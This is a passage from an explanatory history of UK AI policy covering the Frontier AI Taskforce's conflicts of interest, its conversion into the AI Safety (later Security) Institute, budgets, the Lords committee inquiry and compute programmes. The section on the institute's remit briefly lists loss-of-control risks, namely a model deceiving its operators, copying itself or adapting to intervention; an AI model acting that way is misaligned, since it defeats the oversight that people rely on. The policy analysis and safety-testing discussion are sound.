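The taskforce was not the only cause of the board's decline. A former senior official told The Record that ministers had lost interest in the centre as governments changed. By then, it had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The centre had once expected to become independent, perhaps with legal powers, but it became part of DSIT instead. Even so, the government lost its standing group of outside experts on everyday AI just as it set one up for frontier AI.

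### Hogarth's investments

Stowell thanked Hogarth for taking an unpaid public job and said anyone from the industry was bound to have conflicts of interest. She asked how he was managing his. He said he and Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, had gone through every investment he had made and agreed what to do about each, including selling some. He did not name the companies. Stowell suggested that the department publish the details to protect him. He welcomed the idea but preferred to wait until the sales were complete.

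She wrote to the department on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it. Munby offered a private meeting instead, and wrote that they "are putting in place appropriate mitigations" for Hogarth's holdings. In June the government had said that the measures would take effect "from the start of his role", but four months later they were apparently still incomplete.

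The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later published much of what Stowell had asked for. The February 2025 version of its *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, the safety company Conjecture and the AI security company Lakera. Hogarth sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies afterwards.

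He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. He kept his job at Plural, a venture capital fund, but took no part in its decisions about companies directly within the taskforce's scope.

These terms dealt well with Hogarth's own shares, but the department does not say when he sold his stake in Faculty. He sold it although the department had judged the company to be outside the taskforce's scope, and in October 2023 the taskforce announced a contract with Faculty. If he still owned the shares when officials awarded the contract, the rule on purchasing should have kept him out of the decision, but nobody outside government could have checked that at the time.

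The campaign group The Citizens made a broader accusation that month in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), which called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government" and objected to the presence of several effective altruists. The ties to industry deserve more attention than the ties to government, which are expected in a government body whose board included the director of GCHQ. Christiano, for example, advised the taskforce, which had a partnership with ARC Evals, part of the research centre he had co-founded.

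Some overlap was unavoidable, because most people who knew how to test frontier models had learned to do it at the AI companies or at the few non-profits that worked with them. That made disclosure more important. By withholding the joint statement, the department asked the public to trust its private checks on a taskforce meant to stop companies from assessing their own work.

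## The AI Safety Institute and the division of the taskforce's duties

The Frontier AI Taskforce kept its second name for eight weeks. Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that an AI Safety Institute would succeed it. On 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, ministers published the plan in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The taskforce became a permanent institution that day.

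Ministers also used the paper to divide the taskforce's work. The institute took over the safety research and evaluations. The "other core parts of the Taskforce's mission", finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities, would "remain in DSIT as policy functions". The taskforce and the institute were both part of DSIT, so nobody changed department. But the change was bigger than "remain" suggests, because the research team, chair, advisory board and money all went to the institute, which had only one of the three aims the taskforce was given in April.

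By calling the other two aims "core", ministers accepted that the taskforce had been meant to pursue them. Elsewhere in the same paper they described the taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI, which few readers would have guessed from the April announcement. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell of the same date, Donelan (2023) described the change as the taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure" and did not mention the aims that were not passed to the institute. She disclosed them by enclosing the paper, but a peer who read only the letter would have thought that the whole taskforce had become the institute.

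### The summit at Bletchley Park

Hogarth's team had prepared its four demonstrations of AI's dangers for this summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there, according to a letter from HM Treasury. The governments also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on what advanced AI could do and how dangerous it was. Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the taskforce's advisory board, would chair the writing group, and the institute would provide the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies.

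In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that a similar American institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one. By the end of the month, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had told the Communications and Digital Committee that the institute was dealing with the United States and Singapore and preparing for the next summit, in South Korea. A temporary unit modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce would have struggled to keep promises like these, which may be one reason Sunak made the safety work permanent.

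### What the institute was to do

Ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would start with evaluations, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to cover four areas:

- misuse, such as whether a model makes it easier to commit cybercrime or obtain a weapon
- effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased answers and discrimination
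- the strength of a system's safeguards, which testers would examine by attacking whole systems or studying single components
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The department thought only governments could test for some dangers to national security, because the testers needed very sensitive knowledge. Donelan added in her letter that such tests could have legal ramifications for private companies. Presumably, a firm that got weapon designs out of a model might break the law.

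The institute would not pass or fail a model, declare it safe or decide whether a company could release it. The department accepted that testers could underestimate a system. A model may have an ability that testers haven't found a way to bring out, so a clean result can mean that the model is harmless or that the test was poor. Part of the institute's second function, research, was therefore to improve the tests. The institute would also look for safer ways to build AI where companies and universities were doing too little.

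The third function was exchanging information. Competition law and worries about intellectual property can stop AI companies from telling one another about a danger, and the companies had no clear way to tell the government. The institute could act as a go-between. It might also help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from systems already in use.

All of this depended on access that the companies gave voluntarily. They had promised it to the taskforce, but the department said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. Camrose was more confident on 28 November, when he told peers that the largest developers had agreed to hand over their "safety plans and models" for evaluation. If TIME is right that the companies had refused to hand over their model weights, he can only have meant that officials could use the models. All the companies were American except Mistral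 AI of France, and no Chinese company had signed up.

The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen to a company that ignored the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule and that, if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed a new one. This left the institute unable to penalise companies itself. In May 2024 a Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Keir Starmer's government, which took office that July, promised to make the institute a statutory body. Ministers could not then abolish it simply by announcing its closure, but the institute would still need a specific legal power to see unreleased models.

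### What each side gained and lost

The table sets out how the founding paper treated the institute and the two policy functions.

| | AI Safety Institute | Policy functions in DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Evaluations, safety research and exchange of information | New public-sector uses of AI, and stronger British capabilities |
| Leadership | Ian Hogarth as chair, with a chief executive to follow | No named leader |
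| Advisers | The taskforce's advisory board | No board |
| Staff | The taskforce's research team | No stated number |
| Money | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, if still needed | No stated budget |
| Compute | Priority use of the AI Research Resource | No stated priority |

DSIT did have officials working on capability. At the November hearing, Sam Cannicott introduced himself as its deputy director for AI capability. He also answered questions about the institute, so the division was less sharp inside the department than on paper. But a deputy director ranks several grades below the permanent secretary. Hogarth had told the Communications and Digital Committee in September that his instructions from Sunak began, "You report to me and the Secretary of State". Nobody with that sort of access was now responsible for British capability or for AI in public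 services.

The institute may also have lost some access to the Prime Minister. In a written answer of 9 May 2024, Camrose said that it "reports directly to the Secretary of State" and did not mention the Prime Minister. But the question was about how Parliament would learn of the institute's findings, so he had no particular reason to describe every reporting line. Sunak had launched the institute himself and kept Hogarth as chair, and he probably remained accessible to both.

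Responsibility for compute shifted less obviously. In April ministers had promised the taskforce a "crucial role" in the £900 million compute programme, and techUK (2024) noted that it helped to set up the Isambard-AI supercomputer. By November, however, the institute had preferential access to the machines, while the department still decided what else they would be used for.

The division of duties let officials in the policy functions work beside the people who controlled the computing programme, and they no longer had to wait for Hogarth to deal with AI's dangers before he turned to its opportunities. But they lost a central team that could have pushed the rest of government to act. Camrose told peers that individual departments were now identifying their own uses for AI, with education and health as the most likely examples. He did not expect models serving several departments until the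 following year.

There was a good case for separating the two kinds of work. A body that promotes British AI companies has a reason to test their products leniently. American developers might also hesitate to show an unreleased model to officials who were helping a competitor. In September, Neil Lawrence warned that central groups of experts are bad at spreading what they know, which also suggests that the institute was the wrong place to run pilots in schools and hospitals. These arguments support having two bodies, but ministers created only one. They could have given the capability aims a chair and a budget as well, and the government did set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025.

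Ministers repeated their argument from April that safety would help adoption. The department expected the institute's work to "pave the way" for wider use of advanced AI, and Scully (2023) told MPs a week after the summit that the country had to tackle the risks to seize the benefits. The argument has some merit, since a scandal over a dangerous model would put people off using any model. But the institute would help adoption only indirectly, because it would not certify anything as safe.

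### Where the £100 million went

At the November hearing, Baroness Harding thought the institute had £100 million a year. Camrose corrected her, saying it was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total. He promised a written breakdown and sent it on 8 December. Citing his letter, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported that the institute had £100 million for 2023–24 and 2024–25 together, of which £35.5 million was for the first year. That left £64.5 million for 2024–25, and later years would get about the same if the annual sum stayed level, as ministers had promised.

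| Financial year | Budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £35.5 million | The government's figure |
| 2024–25 | £64.5 million | £100 million less £35.5 million |
| 2025–26 to 2029–30 | £322.5 million | Five more years at £64.5 million |
| Total | £422.5 million | The government's round figure is £400 million |

The £400 million almost certainly includes the original £100 million, because the later years come to only £322.5 million. The institute would also spend in two years the money that Lawrence had understood was meant to last five.

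In his letter, Camrose classed 86.6 per cent of the 2023–24 budget (about £30.7 million) as "capital" and 13.4 per cent (about £4.8 million) as "resource". Capital usually means lasting assets, such as buildings and computers, while resource covers running costs, including salaries. The split is puzzling because Hogarth had told peers in September that the money went mainly on recruiting researchers, and Camrose himself had said it went "principally on people".

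HM Treasury's rules on research explain how these statements could fit together. ESA 10, an international accounting system that took effect in Europe in September 2014, treats research as an investment. The Treasury's *Research and Development Costs* said that in government budgets this meant "all research and development costs will be capitalised". The Treasury then proposed to apply the rule to research costs that met the ESA 10 criteria, and stressed that the change affected the balance between capital and current spending rather than the total. Its *Consolidated Budgeting Guidance 2023-24* still had an annex on the subject in the year of the institute's first budget.

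DSIT could therefore have counted both the pay of someone who tests AI models and the computer they use as capital. This means the 86.6 per cent figure does not show whether the institute spent most of its money on equipment, or how much it spent on pay, and it does not contradict Hogarth.

By a rough calculation, most of the £35.5 million budget must have been for things other than staff. The institute had roughly 30 researchers by May 2024. If that many had worked for the whole of 2023–24 at £200,000 each, they would have cost £6 million, or 17 per cent of the budget. Doubling that to allow for civil servants and other staff gives £12 million, about a third. Both figures are probably too high, since the team was much smaller for most of the year.

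Hogarth was describing his first 11 weeks, when he had bought little except people's time. Camrose counted outside experts among the "people" and also mentioned compute and a highly secure place to work. In his letter, he described the spending as a mix of staff, infrastructure and contracts. The institute later also gave out research grants. It set aside £8.5 million for work on the wider social effects of AI, starting with £4 million for about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

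There is no sign that April's capability aims received any identifiable share of the £100 million. In a written answer of 28 September, Camrose still called the money "start-up funding" for the taskforce, and Hogarth had said that month that his recruits would also help apply AI to public services. But in November ministers counted the whole £100 million when they repeated Sunak's claim to be spending more on AI safety than any other country. In December Camrose allotted the same amount to the institute, with most of it going to safety research.

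The taskforce may have spent some money preparing pilots before its duties were divided, since the £35.5 million covered a financial year that began in April. Camrose's phrase "the majority" also allows for some spending outside safety research, though this is more likely to have been on administration than on British language models. The taskforce's help with Isambard-AI strengthened British capability, but the money for the machine came from the separate compute budget. This evidence suggests that within eight months, a fund ministers had announced for infrastructure and public procurement had become a safety institute's budget for its first two years.

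### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) argued that Britain could get the economic benefits of AI only if it dealt with the risks. He said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which the department handled elsewhere.

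This is only partly true of the institute that Sunak's government had founded. Security was within its scope from the beginning, and the weapons and cyberattacks were on its first list of priorities. But so were biased answers and systemic discrimination, and the taskforce had hired Rumman Chowdhury for her expertise in social harms. The founding paper defined AI safety broadly enough to cover psychological, social and economic harm to a single person. Kyle was dropping something the institute had promised to test for, though he could reply that bias had never been the centre of its work.

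Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, reported that the new name followed controversy over signs that Britain was paying less attention to AI safety, and over its refusal, along with the United States, to sign an international agreement on AI. Kyle did not give relations with Washington as a reason for the change, though he praised American companies for leading the way on security risks. He added that the institute had to examine models from every country.

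Citing the report that Bengio had led since the summit, he still warned that AI models themselves might be dangerous, as well as the people who misused them. This was the worry that had done most to attract researchers like Hogarth to the subject. The practical additions were a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and closer ties with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's scientists. Lawrence had asked in 2023 why the ministry was not doing this sort of work, and it was now a partner in it.

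The institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026 are a good example of the work that the 2023 choice led to. They used a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. A model that can answer separate questions about hacking may still fail to carry one plan through many stages, so a test like this is closer to what a real attacker would have to do. Such a test depends on the expert staff and access to models that Hogarth had set out to secure, which did not pass to the policy functions.

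The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. Its mission does not include strengthening British AI companies or spreading AI through public services. If ministers have kept their 2023 funding promise, it has about £65 million a year. After Burnham dissolved DSIT in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. This put it closer to the position Hogarth had when he started.

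## The House of Lords inquiry and the argument that the change went too far

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into what Britain should do about large language models over the next three years. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, questioned Ian Hogarth in September 2023. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. In its report of 2 February 2024, it concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

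The committee supported safety work. It praised the Bletchley summit and wanted ministers to make safety tests compulsory for the most powerful models, because it thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be "naïve". But it complained that ministers were so occupied with rare disasters that they neglected British companies and universities. It also thought they were doing too little about crimes that AI was already making easier, such as fraud and the production of child abuse images.

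The evidence for a pivot was mostly a timeline of government announcements, from the promise in March to build British capability to the creation of the AI Safety Institute in November. Such a timeline shows what ministers wanted people to notice more reliably than what officials were doing, since a department can fund a programme for years without a press release. The committee saw no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments and the change of policy.

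Dame Wendy Hall had told the committee in October that the government had "pivoted" to "the tunnel of safety and security risks". In a later debate, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Griffiths, a Labour member, recalled that the committee's specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, had urged it at the outset to keep its focus on the positive side of the technology. Griffiths said he had disagreed. The committee's preference for opportunity may therefore have come partly from its initial outlook as well as from the evidence.

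### Why a safety focus might defeat itself

The committee argued that too narrow a focus on safety would eventually make Britain worse at safety. Ministers have limited time and money, so focusing on safety leaves less for industry and research. But people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. A country with a weak industry will lose those people to other countries, along with its influence over international rules.

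There is good evidence that the government's attention was limited. Hall said that older priorities were "now slipping", particularly skills, industry's use of AI and help for sectors that AI would disrupt. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the government had necessarily talked a lot about safety because so much effort had gone into the taskforce and the summit. He and his fellow ministers had held 100 meetings to prepare for the summit. The board of the data ethics centre had worried about losing staff to the same effort.

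During 2023 ministers committed £1.5 billion to compute, nearly four times what they expected to spend on the AI Safety Institute by the end of the decade, so spending on safety was not leaving capability work short of money.

The institute did receive far more money than other work on AI's risks. DSIT had also set up a central risk function, a team that monitored all AI risks and advised existing regulators. When Harding asked for its budget, Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, did not know it. In February 2024 the government gave regulators £10 million to prepare for AI, a tenth of the institute's funding for its first two years. These figures fit the committee's word "narrow" better than the idea that safety had taken money from industry.

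For the claim about skills, the committee relied on Moez Draief, who ran the AI company Mozilla.ai. He said that safety work often needed the skills people gained by working on commercial models. He warned that Britain would lack the capability to take advantage of AI if it was not involved in "building or testing models". Hogarth's team had been set up to test models, so it met part of the need Draief described. Hogarth had also hired people from DeepMind, which is owned by Google but does much of its research in London. Britain may need companies to build advanced models in the country more than it needs to own those companies.

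The warning about losing talent was better supported. David Barber, who directs an AI centre at University College London, described cuts to funded PhD places as "alarming". In the government's response to the committee, Donelan (2024) conceded that public money would cover fewer students through the main training centres, and hoped that companies would pay for the rest. But she blamed inflation and higher student stipends, neither of which was related to the taskforce.

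The institute's recruitment also gives the committee some support. In April 2024 Donelan put its researchers' combined experience at 168 years, only 18 more than Hogarth had claimed at the end of October. If they counted in the same way, either hiring had slowed sharply over the winter or experienced people had left. Since the institute had the Prime Minister's backing and a secure budget, this suggests that Britain was short of experienced researchers.

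The Royal Academy of Engineering said that unless Britain quickly became a hub for developing and using language models, it was "likely to lose influence in international conversations on standards and regulatory practices". The summit at Bletchley Park is a counterexample, since 28 countries came although Britain had no leading language model of its own. The academy may still be right in the longer term, because Donelan favoured an "industry-led" system for writing technical standards, and a country with few AI companies will have few people to send to the meetings where they are written.

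The evidence supports the view that safety work is not enough by itself, but it does not show that the government was doing too much of it, because ministers could have kept the institute as it was and done more for industry. The committee recommended something close to this. It wanted funding for socially useful AI, regular progress reports on the government's ten-year AI strategy, and secondments from companies, universities and civil society. It also urged the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the institute, and wanted the institute to do more, such as finding ways to track models after their release.

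### How ministers and their adviser replied

Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, put the criticism to Camrose on 28 November 2023. He replied that he suspected "a false dichotomy". He said people would not adopt AI unless it deserved their trust, so safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation".

Ministers had been saying since April that innovation depends on safety. This is a good argument for making AI reliable, but a weaker one for testing whether a frontier model could help a terrorist make a weapon. Even where innovation does depend on safety, it also requires money, customers and trained staff.

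Stowell asked Camrose to admit at least that the emphasis had shifted, and he replied, "I do acknowledge that". The committee later reported that he had accepted that the "tone" of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk. According to the transcript, he used that word about the March White Paper, saying its tone had "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety". He also regretted that people's language about AI often went too far in one direction or the other. If the government had leaned too far towards innovation in March, part of what the committee called a pivot was a correction.

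Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the work had stayed balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. The committee listed several programmes that supported her view:

- the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a £400,000 competition run by the data ethics centre
- public funding for university research programmes
- BridgeAI, which helps businesses to adopt AI
- fellowships for AI researchers

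The fairness competition cost about 1 per cent of the institute's first-year budget, while BridgeAI received £100 million, as much as the institute's budget for its first two years. McLean was talking about what the government funded and the committee was talking mainly about what ministers gave their attention to, so both could be right. Ministers' attention still matters, because a programme that no minister talks about is easier to cut and businesses are less likely to hear of it.

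### Three routes to a sovereign model

The committee also returned to the question Hall had wanted the taskforce to answer, recommending that the government explore whether it could acquire a language model for public services. It noted that Sweden, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were already developing domestic capabilities, and compared three ways the government could acquire a model.

| Route | Advantages | Drawbacks |
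|---|---|---|
| Buy a finished commercial model | Quick and cheap | Too little oversight of safeguards, bias and privacy; dependence on the supplier |
| Build a model from scratch | More control | Expensive, high-risk research to which government may be poorly suited |
| Commission a developer and run the model on secure government machines | Government sets the safety and ethical standards, and departments can adapt smaller versions | Lower risk, but some remains |

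The committee preferred commissioning because the government would decide what the model had to do and leave the research to specialists. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, had criticised digital projects that the government ran internally. Wooldridge and Mark Girolami had also favoured commissioning in July 2023, on grounds of cost. The government could also try out new safety features on a commissioned model, and so pursue safety and capability with the same money, though the taskforce's critics seldom mentioned this.

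The committee's comparison quoted Epoch's estimates for infrastructure and for a training run but had no price for a commissioned model, so the committee could not say whether the best route was worth the money. It also did not say that the developer had to be British. If an American company won the contract, Britain would get a licence and some useful software but few new researchers, which would do little about the loss of talent on which the committee had based its criticism of the government.

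The committee was cautious about what such a model should do. It thought it was too early to use language models in the legal system or in critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Phil Blunsom of Cohere, a company that develops language models, wanted heavy regulation of any use that affected the course of people's lives.

Camrose had already told the committee that the government would "wait for the evidence" before deciding. He wanted to know what the next models could do, which sectors they could help, and whether there were uses for which companies would not offer good terms. He expected models trained on a new generation of chips to appear over the following year. He said the government's spending on compute would leave it free to acquire a model later.

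Waiting was sensible while models were improving so quickly, and the publicly funded computers kept the option open. But Camrose could not answer his questions just by waiting. The government could learn which public services a model would help only by trying models there, and he told the committee that departments were still identifying what they might do. The committee asked for a study of the options, which would have cost little and supplied some of the evidence he was waiting for.

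Harding asked whether a national strategy should also cover chips, and mentioned Graphcore, a British company that designs processors for AI. Camrose said building a factory for advanced chips would cost tens of billions of pounds and might well fail. He was probably right about the factory, but Graphcore's business was design. Camrose said Britain was very good at designing and making some specialised chips. He said this work was important, but he was not sure it would ever be a very large business.

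### The government's response in spring 2024

Donelan signed the formal response on 17 April, and the government published it on 2 May. She agreed that ministers had to balance innovation against risk, calling this "a key priority", but did not accept that they had got the balance wrong. As evidence, she said the government had invested more than £3.5 billion in British AI since 2014, including £370 million in AI companies through the state-owned British Business Bank. The committee's complaint was about the previous year, which a total going back to 2014 did not address.

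Her newer examples were more relevant. The government had formed a group of business leaders to encourage companies to use AI. It had also created an Incubator for AI, a team of specialists in the Cabinet Office that would develop tools for public services and report directly to Downing Street. When ministers divided the taskforce's duties in November, they had given the public-sector work no leader with that sort of access. The incubator restored it, although in a different department.

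After initially waiting, the government decided against developing a sovereign model, at least for the time being. Donelan wrote that the market for language models was immature and that developing one was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" at this stage. She also cited the cost of the infrastructure. Officials would instead work on improving openly available models for government use.

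Her answer was about the government developing a model itself, which the committee had not recommended. She did not discuss commissioning one or give a figure for the cost. Her plan to use open models was still a reasonable alternative. The government could run and adapt them on its own machines without paying for the original training, although it would depend on others to keep releasing good ones.

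Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May. She was pleased to find more common ground than she had expected, since the government had at first told the press that it did "not accept" the committee's findings. But she pointed out that before the shift, which she dated to between April 2023 and January 2024, ministers had already conceived a substantial proportion of the programmes Donelan cited. Donelan wrote back on 16 May that ministers had introduced many of them "over the past year".

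Neither of them dated the items on the list, but the available dates show that each had a point. Ministers announced £900 million for compute in March 2023, before Stowell's period began, and another £500 million in November, in the middle of it. The second sum was five times the institute's funding for two years. Stowell's starting date is also doubtful, because ministers still put capability first in April 2023 and their public statements changed in June.

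Stowell and Donelan also disagreed about how the government should protect itself from the industry it was studying. Stowell feared "regulatory capture" and wanted ministers to do more than collect declarations of interest. Donelan replied that hiring technical experts had made the government less reliant on outsiders. That is a good argument for having an institute, but the experts had often come from the companies the institute was testing.

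Some people also questioned that spring what the focus on safety had achieved. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs* cited an April Politico story that found the institute had not yet been able to test models extensively before their release. Developers had agreed to such tests at the summit five months earlier.

### The debate of 21 November 2024

By the time the Lords debated the report, Labour had been in office for more than four months and Camrose was in opposition. He now called the report "compelling, balanced" and "excellent".

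Stowell told the House that the greatest danger was failing to take the opportunities AI offered. She cited an estimate that France had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain, and criticised Labour for cancelling the exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh. Peers who discussed the reason for the cancellation mentioned the gap in the public finances, and none blamed the safety institute. This fits poorly with the committee's theory, since capability projects could evidently lose their funding without any competition from safety.

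Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, wondered whether Britain had already missed its chance with the largest language models. He thought Britain might do better to build services on existing models, using the country's own data. Baroness Wheatcroft worried that the government would have to rely on a few overseas companies to provide essential services, and asked whether Labour had any "fresh thinking" about a sovereign model.

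Lord Tarassenko, who had dismissed competition with the largest American models as pointless, proposed instead a set of medium-sized models trained on NHS records with the patients' identities removed. They would learn from scans, laboratory tests and hospital notes together, so that a model could, for example, connect how a disease looked under a microscope with how it looked on a scan. A family doctor puzzled by an illness could ask for a likely diagnosis, a suitable drug and a warning about any other medicines the patient was taking.

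NHS staff would use the models for free, while companies and academic researchers would pay. Tarassenko thought the fees would cover the costs within five years and produce a surplus for hospitals and surgeries. He did not say how much the government would have to spend first, and his forecast depended on customers who had not yet seen the product. Still, he specified the users, data and source of income, which advocates of a British model had mostly left out in early 2023. He declared an interest as a director of Oxehealth, a company that uses AI in healthcare.

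Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, thought the committee had made the opposite mistake by taking the worst danger too lightly. Its report gave seven of its 259 paragraphs to the possibility that people would lose control of AI, with potentially fatal results for humanity. Strasburger was unwilling to rely on the committee's stated hope that such concerns would decline as people understood the technology better.

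Lord Vallance, who had set up the Vaccine Taskforce as chief scientific adviser in 2020, replied for the government as science minister. He promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models, and a basis in law for the institute. He also promised a plan for growth, which Matt Clifford was writing. According to Hansard, Vallance called the case for building models on trusted British data "crucial", but he did not commit the government to building one.

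Labour was thus keeping the safety work while promising more for industry, much as the committee had wanted. The institute had also made progress since the spring. Vallance told peers that it had just published a detailed report on its pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The judgement on catastrophic risk

Hogarth had defended dealing with the dangers first because he thought some were urgent. The committee judged that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it would not rule them out. Its complaint depended on this judgment, because if a catastrophe was likely within a year or two, Hogarth was right to put the dangers first and the complaint was trivial by comparison.

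It borrowed its definition of a catastrophe from the government's National Risk Register: more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. It considered three plausible causes:

- a model that helped someone make and release a biological or chemical agent
- much more destructive tools for cyberattacks
- the failure of a model that controlled essential services such as water or electricity

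The harms it expected sooner were smaller, ranging from "minor" to "moderate" on the register's scale, which means at most 200 deaths or damage in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

The committee said most of its evidence supported this judgement. Its sources included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which could lose business if the public thought a catastrophe was near. But some critics accused the same companies of exaggerating the dangers to win favourable rules, so it is hard to say which way their interests would have biased them.

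A greater weakness was that nobody had agreed on the warning signs. McLean told the committee that scientists understood the early indicators of a pandemic but had not worked out the equivalent for AI, and that doing so was part of the institute's job. The committee called the gap an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the institute to publish a list of warning indicators as an immediate priority. The committee's confidence about the next three years therefore rested on expert opinion, with no agreed measurement to show when that opinion was out of date.

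Counting from publication, the three years end in February 2027, so four months remained in October 2026. In spring 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The test is relevant to the second of the committee's causes. In early 2024 the committee had cited research suggesting that models could not yet carry out sophisticated attacks with little human help.

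A test like this can measure how far a model gets through an attack on a simulated network, but it cannot show whether the model would succeed against a real organisation whose staff were trying to stop it, whether a criminal could get hold of the model, or how many people would be hurt. The committee defined catastrophe by deaths and financial losses, neither of which can be calculated from a score in a simulation. The score can make the committee's judgement more or less plausible, but it cannot prove the judgement wrong.

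Three years without a catastrophe would not prove it right either. Someone who in February 2024 put the chance of a catastrophe by February 2027 at 20 per cent would have had ample reason to deal with the dangers first, but would still have thought there was an 80 per cent chance that none would happen.

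## What became of the pilots, the supercomputers and the sovereign model

The promises ministers made about capability in April 2023 outlasted both the taskforce and the government that set it up. By December 2026 most of the promised work was under way, usually late and under different management.

| Aim in April 2023 | Position by December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First pilots in public services within six months | No sign of a taskforce pilot by the deadline; departments and the Incubator for AI took up the work | Deadline missed, work moved |
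| About £900 million of compute, with the taskforce helping to direct it | Isambard-AI has run since July 2025; Labour cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2024 and funded it again in 2025 | Partly met, partly delayed |
| "Sovereign" capability in foundation models | No sign of a government order for a national model; a £500 million fund backs British AI companies | Delayed and redefined |
| Public procurement that creates opportunities for innovation | A £100 million scheme opened in August 2026 and awarded its first contracts in December | Delayed |

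### Pilots in public services

The taskforce almost certainly missed its 24 October 2023 deadline for pilots. Hogarth did not announce one in his progress report six days later, and at the end of November Viscount Camrose told peers that departments were still identifying uses for AI. A department may have tried something without publicity, but ministers who had promised pilots would surely have announced one if they could.

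The Incubator for AI, a team of specialists that Sunak's government had set up in the Cabinet Office, then took on some of the work. One of its tools, Minute, writes up meetings and by January 2026 supported about 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a review of the first year of Labour's AI plan. That averages about 45 officials per authority, more than a pilot but far from broad use. Another tool, Extract, turns planning documents into data, and the government expected to offer it to every council by spring 2026.

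Schools were further behind. Ministers had suggested in April 2023 that AI could give teachers more time to teach. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, wrote in her foreword to the 2026 review that the government had "launched" trials of AI tutoring in schools. The main text, however, describes the trials only as announced, with tenders to follow by March 2026. The government thought the tools could eventually give one-to-one tuition to up to 450,000 children on free school meals. It was also building a store of curriculum and assessment material to make AI more accurate for teachers.

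The NHS had gone furthest. AI assisted with a third of its chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and the government said AI had halved treatment times for stroke patients. Ministers had mentioned faster diagnosis as one of the benefits in April 2023. These figures are good evidence that hospitals use AI, but software that reads X-rays can be a specialised program trained only for that job, so they provide little evidence that hospitals use foundation models.

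Neil Lawrence warned in 2023 that a central group of experts would struggle to spread its knowledge. Minute's modest reach after two years somewhat supports his warning, since the incubator is also a central group. The UK government acknowledged that "previous governments started piloting AI" and claimed credit for preparing to use it on a larger scale. Pilots therefore took place before July 2024, even if the taskforce did not run them.

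### The supercomputers

In March 2023, following the government's Future of Compute Review, ministers promised £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource. In October the University of Edinburgh announced that it would host the exascale machine. The university expected it to be 50 times faster than any existing computer in Britain, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025). In November ministers promised another £500 million for compute.

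Within a month of taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of the roughly £1.5 billion that Sunak's ministers had committed during 2023. Scottish Financial Review's *Threat to supercomputer a blow for Scots finance* (2024) reported that this included £800 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The university had already built a £31 million facility to house the supercomputer, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024).

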